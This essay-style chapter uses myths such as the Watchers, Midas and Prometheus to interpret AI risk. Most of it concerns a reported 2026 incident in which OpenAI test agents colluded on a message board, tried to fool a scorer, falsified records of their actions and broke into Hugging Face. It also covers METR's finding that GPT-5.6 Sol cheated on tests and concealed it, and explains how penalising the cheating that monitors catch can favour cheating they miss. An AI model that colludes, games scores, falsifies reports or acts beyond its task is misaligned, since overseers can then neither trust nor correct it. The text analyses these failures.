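The Watchers, unlike Lucifer, agree to fall as a group, so their story may fit incidents in which many AI agents go wrong together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) compares the agents with the Watchers and asks why people retell such events as stories about a single actor. The agents left an unusually full record, so it is possible to check how far the comparison holds.

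### What the agents did

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, including the agents' written reasoning.

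Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of them, which took the name PHASEONE10841, found that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face that reached private datasets and code.

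The agents developed habits as they worked. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and owner to avoid interfering with each other's work. On July 9 one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, because the main list had grown too long. Other agents used its mailbox, and the practice spread.

Some agents became coordinators. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI withheld). PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

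The agents also held one another to promises. Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter wrote, "Please honor commit."

### The oath on Mount Hermon

In the Book of the Watchers, the opening part of the Second Temple Jewish work 1 Enoch, angels see human women and decide to take them as wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, worries that the others will back out and tells them, "I alone shall have to pay the penalty of a great sin" (in the translation by Charles in *The Apocrypha and Pseudepigrapha of the Old Testament*, which spells his name Semjaza). The others propose that they all swear an oath, with curses on themselves if they abandon the plan. Two hundred of them come down on Mount Hermon, which takes its name from the oath.

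The marriages produce giants, who eat everything people have and then eat the people themselves. The angel Azazel teaches men to make swords and jewellery, while others teach enchantments and astrology. The souls of the dead appeal to heaven for justice, and God sends the archangels to punish the angels responsible. Raphael binds Azazel in darkness in the desert. Michael binds Shemihazah in the valleys of the earth for seventy generations, together with the associates who had sworn the oath so that he would not be punished alone.

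### How many messages become one actor

Grinbaum's argument has two parts, one about the agents and one about the people who describe them. The first part starts with the message board. Once an agent can ask others for help or copy what they did, it has their messages to respond to as well as its task. The agents then develop conventions. They learned what HOLD meant from one another, not from a human. An agent that saw others using the word in a certain way used it the same way, which made the usage a little firmer for the next agent. These conventions lead to roles, which outlast the agents that fill them because a coordinator whose run ends can leave its notes to a successor.

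After that, the agents begin to treat the group's expectations as a reason to act. Grinbaum's best example is an agent called KAM1196A, which promised to take part in a risky experiment and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." When it then tried to postpone the experiment, another agent reminded it of its commitment, and KAM1196A's reasoning ended with "We'll honor." The agents had made the rule themselves through thousands of small exchanges, but KAM1196A now faced it as if it came from above. Grinbaum calls this loop self-transcendence, a term he takes from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. A queue has the same structure, because it consists only of the people standing in it, yet anyone who arrives has to go to the back.

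He names the resulting entity the Board, capitalized to distinguish it from the message board where the agents posted. He says the Board had no designer, survived the loss of individual members, contained different roles and changed what agents did. He doesn't think it had legitimate authority or was a person who could be held responsible. He treats the agents' written reasoning as the reasons they gave, which may not be what caused their behavior inside the model. The same caution applies to words like "believed" and "wanted" in any account of the incident.

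The second half of the argument is that readers need a shorter story to understand the incident, because nobody can read 70,000 messages and 1,300 very long transcripts. A story needs someone to do things in it, so "these agents did these thousand things" becomes "the collective did this." Grinbaum compares this to Rousseau's social contract, in which separate people become a political body in an instant. Rousseau could explain what it means for many people to count as one body by imagining a meeting where they signed the contract, whether or not one took place. The oath on Mount Hermon does the same for the Watchers, and its story also names the place and the participants. A Hermon moment, in Grinbaum's sense, happens when people retell the slow, scattered formation of a group as a single founding act.

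He found that within days of the METR report, newspapers and websites were already close to telling the incident this way. Reuters wrote of a coordinated "swarm" of "rogue" agents, another outlet ran a headline about a "rogue AI collective", and Gizmodo described a "hierarchical quasi-government" and a hive mind. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) numbered its findings like scenes, among them "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own".

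These examples partly support Grinbaum's argument by showing that reporters quickly gave the incident a protagonist. But "swarm" and "hive mind" refer to a group, and neither describes a founding event. Axios comes closest, with one agent that creates the board and hands over to a "new boss". Grinbaum himself says the press shows only the first stages, and he predicts that later memory may compress the incident further, perhaps into PHASEONE10841's request for help.

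### Looking for the oath in the logs

No agent in the logs proposed that they all become one. Grinbaum acknowledges this and says that his argument doesn't depend on finding such a message. There are, however, several possible founding scenes. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been making improvised message boards since at least May. A transcript from June 26 shows an agent finding one. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6, when it replaced the server, and by July 8 agents had started another. PHASEONE10841 set up the main board about five hours later without knowing about the other one. When replies came in, it didn't recognize itself as a founder but concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

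The repetition is more informative than any one of these scenes. OpenAI erased the board, and different agents built a new one within two days. That points to causes that all the agents shared, such as their training, the impossible tasks and a server that let them see one another's activity. Someone who read a plain description of those causes would expect a new board under the same conditions. The story of a conspiracy that started with an oath would instead lead them to expect erasing the oath and dispersing the conspirators to set it back badly.

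Looking for a Shemihazah leads to a similar mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE[big], the obvious candidate, was not a primary coordinator of the attack, although the Axios account moves straight from its assignments to the 700 agents that joined the attack. The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have started with PHASEONE10841. Another agent found the opening, and others directed the work once it was under way. PHASEONE[big] disengaged from the attack when it produced nothing for its own project. Shutting it down as the ringleader would have left the attack much as it was.

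The agents in the "hive mind" did not always know what the others were doing. One posted a plan with serious consequences and promised to wait for vetoes, but waited only about forty seconds. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite its HOLD and, in the investigators' paraphrase, blamed someone "reckless or malign". After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which a single mind would have no reason to do.

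"Sacrifice" is closer to the truth, because agents did risk their own tasks for information that only others could use. One described its contribution as altruistic. But many of the volunteers thought they had already lost, because they had seen the answer to their task in a way they believed would disqualify them. The recruiter who asked for a commitment also said there would be "NO scoring value loss". Others changed their minds. Agent 49903 invented a way for agents to send the board information about the scoring after they had finished, at some risk to their own scores. Several agents near the end of their runs tried it, but when 49903's turn came, it decided the benefit didn't justify the risk and deleted its own version a few minutes before submitting.

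Retellings can also exaggerate numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes "thousands" of agents collaborating on the board, but the investigators counted about 1,200.

### What the agents were after

The Watchers leave heaven to get something their position forbids them, while the agents were trying to get a pass mark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks, including the impossible ones. But they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. Most of the large projects on the board were attempts to fool that scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an "offshoot" of the cheating.

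OpenAI had never set up a scorer of that kind. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

SC Media's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* calls the same events a "reward hacking" operation, a less exciting description than rebellion but a much better fit. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they meant to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. A reader who expects rebels will instead take the falsified records as proof that the agents were hiding from their masters.

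A plain account can also be too mild. The programmer Simon Willison calls the incident an "accidental cyber-attack", although he also writes of an "agent swarm". OpenAI did not intend the attack, but Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized it as unethical and outside their task and joined in anyway, because it might help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part at some point, some perhaps only briefly. Dismissing this as a malfunction would overlook how easily the agents set aside an objection they had written down themselves.

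### Is "collective" already too much?

Some critics would reject both Grinbaum's vocabulary and the newspapers'. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes the breach as "a simulation of thought copying hacker games" that met poor security. It holds that a language model can't decide anything because it has no mind or memory. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), makes the milder complaint that AI research has always been full of misleading metaphors such as "thinking" and "understanding".

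This is a fair reply to "hive mind", but it doesn't weaken Grinbaum's argument much, because he attributes no consciousness or fellow feeling to the agents and puts the Board in the same class as queues and markets. An objection based on memory is also weak. Whatever a single agent could remember, the Board kept notes that later agents found, and those notes affected what they did next.

In Grinbaum's account, the rules acquired their authority on the board. A better objection, which makes no claims about minds, is that the agents may simply have taken the messages they found there as instructions, a possibility Wijk and colleagues mention. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and one researcher told the investigators that these agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains why KAM1196A obeyed, its obedience came from OpenAI's training,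 and it might have obeyed a single stranger too. Showing agents the same request with different numbers of other agents supporting it would test this. Grinbaum cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which majorities did shift the judgement of language models, which gives his account some support. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover training, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

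The agents were also much more alike than the word "collective" suggests. About 95% of those in the attack were runs of one model, a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Watchers need an oath because any of the two hundred might desert, but a thousand copies of one model working on similar problems might make the same choice without one. The investigators suspect this likeness is why agents often understood messages that looked far too brief to make sense.

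The evidence is also a problem, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. People can check the mailboxes and message counts against the board itself, so these are fairly safe from this bias. Striking anecdotes about loyalty and commitment are less safe, and Grinbaum, who relies on them, admits that nobody knows how typical they are.

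Even so, "collective" is useful if it means a changing set of agents, their shared notes and the habits those notes passed on. It leads people to expect that the work will continue when one agent stops, as it did when PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. It also gives safety testers a reason to test agents in groups. A developer that tested each agent alone would not have learned how an agent responds when a peer asks it to keep a promise. The story of the Watchers, unlike that of Lucifer, is a quick way to illustrate this.

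### Who answers for it

Grinbaum worries about whom the story leads readers to blame. A phrase like "rogue AI collective" gives them a culprit, and they may then look less closely at the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Other writers have tried to turn attention back to those people. In *Agentic AI Apocalypse?*, religionprof (2026) tells readers "This Is Not Skynet", referring to the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and directs them to "the Humans Holding the Keys". The Los Angeles Times goes further and claims that the bots' handlers still control them, and that the handlers encouraged the behavior and then stopped paying attention.

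The claim about control is wrong, at least for this incident. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, and for several days they were not. But people can be responsible for something they have lost control of, just as an owner can be responsible for a dog that has escaped. OpenAI had warnings. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared server on June 26, and their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness, replaced the server and approved a restart on July 7. It also deliberately ran the test without the filters that normally limit what its released model will do in hacking. People made all of these decisions. Some may have been reasonable at the time, but a story whose only characters are agents leaves no room to ask whether they were.

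The Book of the Watchers does raise the question of the supervisor's responsibility. When the archangels bring the complaint of the dead before God, they add that he knew everything before it happened and allows it ("Thou dost suffer them"). They also remind him that he gave Shemihazah authority over the others. God doesn't answer. He orders the punishments and says of Azazel, "to him ascribe all sin", although two hundred angels swore the oath and Azazel was not their leader. The story also shows how blaming a single culprit can end questions about the supervisor.

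The investigation by METR and Redwood Research had a similar gap. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered what the agents did, what they wrote in their reasoning and whether the benchmark contributed. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Reporters who relied on the METR and Redwood inquiry therefore had much more to tell about the agents than about the company.

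The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the training data and permission to run the models involved. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and closed it to researchers. This resembles Raphael's imprisonment of Azazel. It may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing why the model behaved as it did.

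## Do the golem, the genie and King Midas describe how AI goals go wrong?

The oddest fact about the Hugging Face attack is that the agents carried it out for the sake of a test score. The stories of Lucifer and the Watchers don't help explain this. Stories in which a servant or a spell does what somebody asked for, with disastrous results, come closer. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then his food turns to gold too. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. Writers on AI have used such stories since at least 1960, mostly to warn that a machine may pursue the goal people gave it instead of the goal they had in mind.

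The golem fits badly in this group, although people often include it. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) retells the best-known version, in which Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man of clay to protect the city's Jews from attacks. The golem does this job well, but the rabbi has to deactivate it every Sabbath, and one week he forgets. In most versions it then becomes a monster, and he has to destroy it. The failure comes from a safety routine that depended on one man's memory, not from a badly worded order. Barthelmess and Furbach suggest that the plot in which a creature turns on its maker should be named after the golem instead of Frankenstein, whose monster became violent only because people rejected it.

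### Wiener's broom

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. His counterexample was a checkers program. It scored each legal move on factors such as how many pieces it would have left and how freely they could move. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to match the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

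Wiener argued that if a machine can outplay its maker, the maker may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. He illustrated this delay with the sorcerer's apprentice, who is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they get no signals about where their limbs are. An off switch is little use to someone who learns too late that they should have pressed it. Wiener's business example was a bottle factory whose owner runs it at maximum output until he goes bankrupt, because he learns about the unsold bottles six months after he should have stopped.

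The article's second idea is that magic takes people literally. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even as the country is destroyed. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His warning applies only to machines that people can't effectively interfere with once they have started them.

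In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener treated literalness as the main problem. He gave the golem only a few lines and based his argument on other stories, above all W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal-minded.

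Two of his stories don't really support this. In the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, the fisherman never gets to make a wish. The jinni has spent ages in a jar and vowed to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives by flattering him into climbing back in, so the story is about containing something hostile. The monkey's paw does grant a wish for £200, but a merely literal spell could have supplied the money in countless ways and would have had no particular reason to kill the son. The holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that defying fate is foolish, so the cruelty is deliberate. Someone who applies the story to AI can easily carry over the cruelty as well as the literalness, and then expect a system that looks for the most painful reading of an order.

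Wiener's practical advice has aged better than his choice of stories. He observed that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong, so a mistaken wish is most dangerous when nobody can tell until the end whether it has come true. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He thought failsafe devices were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognized. For machine translation, he recommended that an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, which is similar to how developers now train models on people's scores. He also proposed a less demanding check, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient,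 and he was right, since two machines that left the text in English would pass it.

### The wish without the genie

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), removed the malice from the story by replacing the genie with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The device contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also change the odds of an outcome by setting how often each result triggers a reset. Suppose the device resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails. Of 200 coin tosses, about 100 land heads and 100 land tails. Only one of the heads and 99 of the tails avoid a reset, so the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1.

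Yudkowsky then imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the son shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding exceptions, but each one covers only an accident he has already thought of. A human rescuer wouldn't need the list, because it would never occur to them to blow up the house. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

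This device discards futures that score badly, without wanting anything or misreading anybody. It goes wrong because many terrible futures score well. It is a better comparison for machine learning than a genie is, because training also works by selection. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, notes how strongly Wiener's 1960 article overlaps with earlier discussions on that online forum, where much of the early debate about AI risk took place.

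Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the name "King Midas problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019) for the danger of giving a machine an objective that turns out not to be what people want. He blames the usual way of building AI, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine optimizes it. He proposes machines that start out unsure of what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would behave like the agent in the shutdown example that treats a shutdown as information, and it would be safe only while it stayed unsure. In Ovid's version of the myth, the god Bacchus lets Midas undo his wish by washing in a river.

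### A program that passes every test

In practice, developers meet this problem as reward hacking. Suppose they are training a coding agent, and one of its exercises is to write a program that counts the days between two dates. They score each attempt on 20 tests that the agent can see, each consisting of two dates and the right answer. In most attempts, the agent writes a program that does the arithmetic but mishandles some leap years. In a few, it writes a program that returns the stored answer if the dates match one of the 20 tests and zero otherwise.

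| Program | Visible tests passed | Score | New dates it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the arithmetic | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | About 90% |
| Looks up the answers | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | Almost none |

The training algorithm uses only the score. It compares each attempt with the average and makes the better ones more likely. If the agent looks up the answers in one attempt out of 100, the average score is 0.901. The honest program scores just below that, so it becomes slightly less likely, while the lookup program scores 0.099 above it and becomes much more likely. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a lookup by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 99, are even after about 48 rounds, and reach 99 to 1 after about 96. Real training is messier, but it also makes lookups more likely.

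The example depends on three conditions. The agent has to try the lookup at least once, because training can't reinforce something that never happens. The honest program also has to score worse, because if it passed all 20 tests, the two programs would tie. And the developers have to rely on tests that the agent can see. If they add hidden tests, and the honest program passes 90% of them while the lookup program passes none, three are enough on average to put the honest program ahead, because 18 plus 2.7 is more than 20. An agent therefore has a lot to gain from finding the hidden tests.

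AI systems have failed in similar ways for decades. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list a soccer-playing system that touched the ball repeatedly to collect credit for possession, and a 1982 program, built to make discoveries, that found a way to cheat. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* criticizes people for treating the problem as new, and traces it back through Wiener and the social scientists Goodhart and Campbell, who wrote in the 1970s about what happens in human institutions when people use a measure as a target. A school that drills its pupils on last year's exam questions is doing roughly what the lookup program does.

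### Does the genie know what people mean?

The teachers in that school understand the purpose of an exam, whereas the magic in most of the tales grants a wish without any understanding of its purpose. Critics of the image concentrate on this difference. A current language model asked how to get an old woman out of a burning house will not suggest blowing up the gas main. Wiener had noticed part of the difficulty himself. In 1960 he wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. His example was the clever Greek slaves who must often have run the affairs of their Roman masters. He didn't explain how a machine that intelligent could also follow orders as literally as the enchanted broom.

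Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of the objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). One of his examples is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed Mickey Mouse's scene as the apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, calling it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In Soares's account, the broom Mickey tells to fill a cauldron floods the room because the objective he gave it left out other things he cares about. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he meant and not what he literally said, and that he didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

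He separates the task of specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of getting a system to act on it. He says MIRI expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement. People can read and check those judgements, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or keep quiet. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to be incapable of understanding people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

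The usual reply comes from the title of a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A powerful system will work out what people want, but that knowledge won't necessarily motivate it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes compares this to how people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but haven't concluded from this that contraceptives are wrong. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky insists that his essay on wishes was always about how much information human values contain, not what an AI could understand. The amount of information affects how much somebody would have to get right for a system to want the same things people do.

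One reviewer of Barnett's post calls Yudkowsky's essay "a glorious parable about AI and genies" and won't read it as a remark about algorithmic complexity alone. Whatever Yudkowsky intended, the objection is fair as a comment on the genie image, because an essay that opens by sorting genies into three kinds will leave many people thinking that AI systems misunderstand requests.

Barnett also disputes what the slogan means. He reads Bensinger as saying that the genie cares too much about the function its programmers gave it and maximizes that function against their intentions. If so, a better function should help, and language models are evidence that one is within reach. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

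Another reply is that an ordinary person's judgement may be good enough for choosing among ordinary plans but not for guiding a system that searches far more widely than people can. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky elsewhere asks only that an AI very probably not kill everyone. That answers anyone who demands perfect values, but it doesn't address the point about search. Even if a ranking of outcomes is wrong in only one case out of a million, a system that looks for the highest-ranked outcome could still choose that one, as in the gas main example.

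Barnett's argument is the stronger one for current language models. Restating it a year later, he said that people around 2015 commonly imagined giving an AI a specific goal, perhaps written in Python or C++, which it would follow literally. Developers instead start by training language models on human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models therefore need some grasp of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage. The same essay grants that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it.

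But most of this exchange is about instructions, and the date program went wrong because of a score. A model may understand a customer's request correctly and still have a habit from training that conflicts with it. Its understanding of English doesn't determine whether it will follow the request or the habit. The Hugging Face agents, for example, wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it.

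### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a figure it trusted. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model broke the rules or used a loophole. Scored that way, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours,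 which is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety documentation, quoted by R&D World. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared, so the post is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

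These results support half of the image. The gap between the measure and what people meant by it was wide enough to change an estimate 24-fold. But the wish stories don't include a system that hides how it carried out its orders. The enchanted broom doesn't try to hide the flood from the sorcerer, and a system that simply took its orders too literally would have no reason to do so.

A model can hide its cheating without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose the developers in the date example add a monitor that scores any lookup program it detects as zero. If it detects half of them, the lookup averages 0.5 and loses to the honest program's 0.9. But a disguised lookup that the monitor detects only one time in 20 averages 0.95, so training will favour it. Penalizing the cheating that people notice can therefore produce cheating that they miss. METR measured Sol's behaviour, which doesn't settle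 whether its habits arose this way.

The definition of cheating is also METR's own, and a model may take a shortcut because nobody ruled it out. One way to test this would be to state the rule plainly at the start of each task and measure how far the cheating rate falls. If it fell to almost nothing, the stories would be right that the problem lies in what people forget to say, but if the model kept cheating, better wording would not be the remedy.

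### What the stories leave out

Midas makes his own wish and suffers for it himself, whereas many people shape what a commercial model does. Developers decide what to train it on, other people or automatic checks score its outputs, and a customer types the request. Somebody who asked for nothing can suffer the results, as Hugging Face did. When a coding agent delivers a lookup table, the customer may have asked clearly for the right thing. The program satisfies a score that somebody else chose months earlier, so the advice to be careful what you wish for would help that person but not the customer.

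Wiener criticized what he called the gadget worshiper, who admires machines partly because he can avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that nobody fully understands. Wiener compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. A wish story can also let the person who made the wish avoid responsibility, if everyone blames the genie.

The stories also tend to make the first mistake final, or to leave the rescue to a sorcerer or a god. Developers can usually look at what a model does, change the tests and train it again, and Wiener wanted people to preserve this kind of correction. How much it helps depends on what developers can notice. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has an emergency button for regret, and the device avoids futures in which anyone presses it. After the explosion, the son reaches for the button and a burning beam falls on him.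 The device tracked whether he pressed the button, which was only a stand-in for whether he was satisfied. User complaints and monitor warnings have the same limitation.

Finally, the stories leave out how a goal gets into the system. The words of a wish become the spell's purpose, but training has no step at which a stated goal becomes the system's own. An agent that scores 1.00 on the date exercise may have learned a trick for dates, a habit of storing answers whenever it can see the tests, or a habit of doing whatever satisfies an automatic checker. Each would produce the same score but very different behavior on other work. So a system won't necessarily maximize the score its developers used at any cost, as the genie would. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. To find out which habit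 they have produced, developers have to give the agent other kinds of work, including some where it can't see any tests, and read what it writes.

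## What do Prometheus, Babel and Moloch say about the people who build AI?

People who write about AI use stories about makers and societies to explain why companies keep building a technology that some of their own leaders call dangerous. Prometheus steals fire for humanity, the people of Babel start a tower meant to reach heaven, and parents burn their children as offerings to Moloch. The stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who each make one careless request, don't explain why the companies continue.

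### One theft, two verdicts

The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BC, treats Prometheus as a trickster whose cleverness does everybody serious harm. In the *Theogony*, Prometheus cheats Zeus out of the best part of a sacrificed ox. Zeus keeps fire from people in response, so Prometheus steals it and carries it down in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night.

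Zeus punishes humanity as well as Prometheus. In *Works and Days*, he has the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sends her as a gift to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus has warned him never to accept anything from Zeus, but Epimetheus forgets and sees his mistake only after he has accepted her. The brothers' names mean roughly "forethought" and "afterthought". Pandora opens a jar, releasing sickness and hardship into the world, and only hope is left inside when she closes it.

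In *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, the same thief is a benefactor, and Pandora does not appear. Zeus is a new tyrant who wanted to wipe out the human race, and Prometheus stopped him. Nailed to a rock, Prometheus says that people lived like ants in sunless caves until he helped them, and he lists his gifts, which include numbers, writing, medicine and ships as well as fire. He admits that he broke the rules on purpose, though he hadn't expected such a harsh punishment.

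Anyone who compares AI to stolen fire has to choose a version of the Prometheus myth, and writers on opposite sides have done so. The philosopher Hans Jonas opened *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) with a Prometheus finally free of his chains, whose new powers call for an ethics of voluntary restraint. Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with people nearby and with effects that somebody could usually put right, whereas the effects of modern technology build up over generations and may be permanent. He concluded that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, and that people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a competing forecast of benefit.

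Jonas's rule is clearest when holding back is safe. It doesn't help much when going without a technology could also end in disaster, for example because nobody developed a medicine in time to stop a pandemic, since there are then two forecasts of disaster to compare. It also gives no guidance on how unlikely a disaster has to be before people may ignore it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people already have far too much of this fear. In a June 2023 essay, summarized by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he wrote that the fear of our own technology destroying us is "deeply coded into our culture", and traced it from the Greeks to *Frankenstein*. He has also called the belief in AI risk a cult. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which his firm, a16z, published that October, he wrote under the heading "Lies" that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in the updated forms of Frankenstein,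 Oppenheimer and the Terminator. Hagy (2023), who reported on the manifesto for *Fortune*, read it as saying that we must get past this fear.

On a podcast about the manifesto, Andreessen added that the myth concentrates on fire as a weapon. PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale* calls his reading completely wrong. It is right about weapons, since nobody in Hesiod or Aeschylus burns anything down with the stolen fire. But its title goes too far, because Hesiod does draw a moral from the story, that nobody can get around the will of Zeus. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, has also published a friendlier use of the myth, by a speaker who describes feeling like Prometheus bringing down fire when he gave ChatGPT to his eight-year-old.

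Tracing a fear to old stories doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. In 2014, Barthelmess and Furbach made an argument about robots similar to Andreessen's. They attributed Western unease to religious stories in which God or the gods punish people for overreaching, and to the industrial revolution, when English workers smashed weaving machines and the government executed some of the workers. They concluded that robots were no real menace. But they also worried about particular machines. They described the use of armed drones in countries not officially at war and called for a ban on robots built to harm people.

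### What fire leaves out

The Prometheus story fits AI best where a benefit and a harm arrive together. A model that can find security holes for a network's defenders can also find them for attackers. In Hesiod, though, Zeus adds the harm afterwards, out of spite, by sending Pandora, and Epimetheus could have turned her away and kept the fire. A developer usually can't separate the benefit from the harm so neatly, because both come from the same skill.

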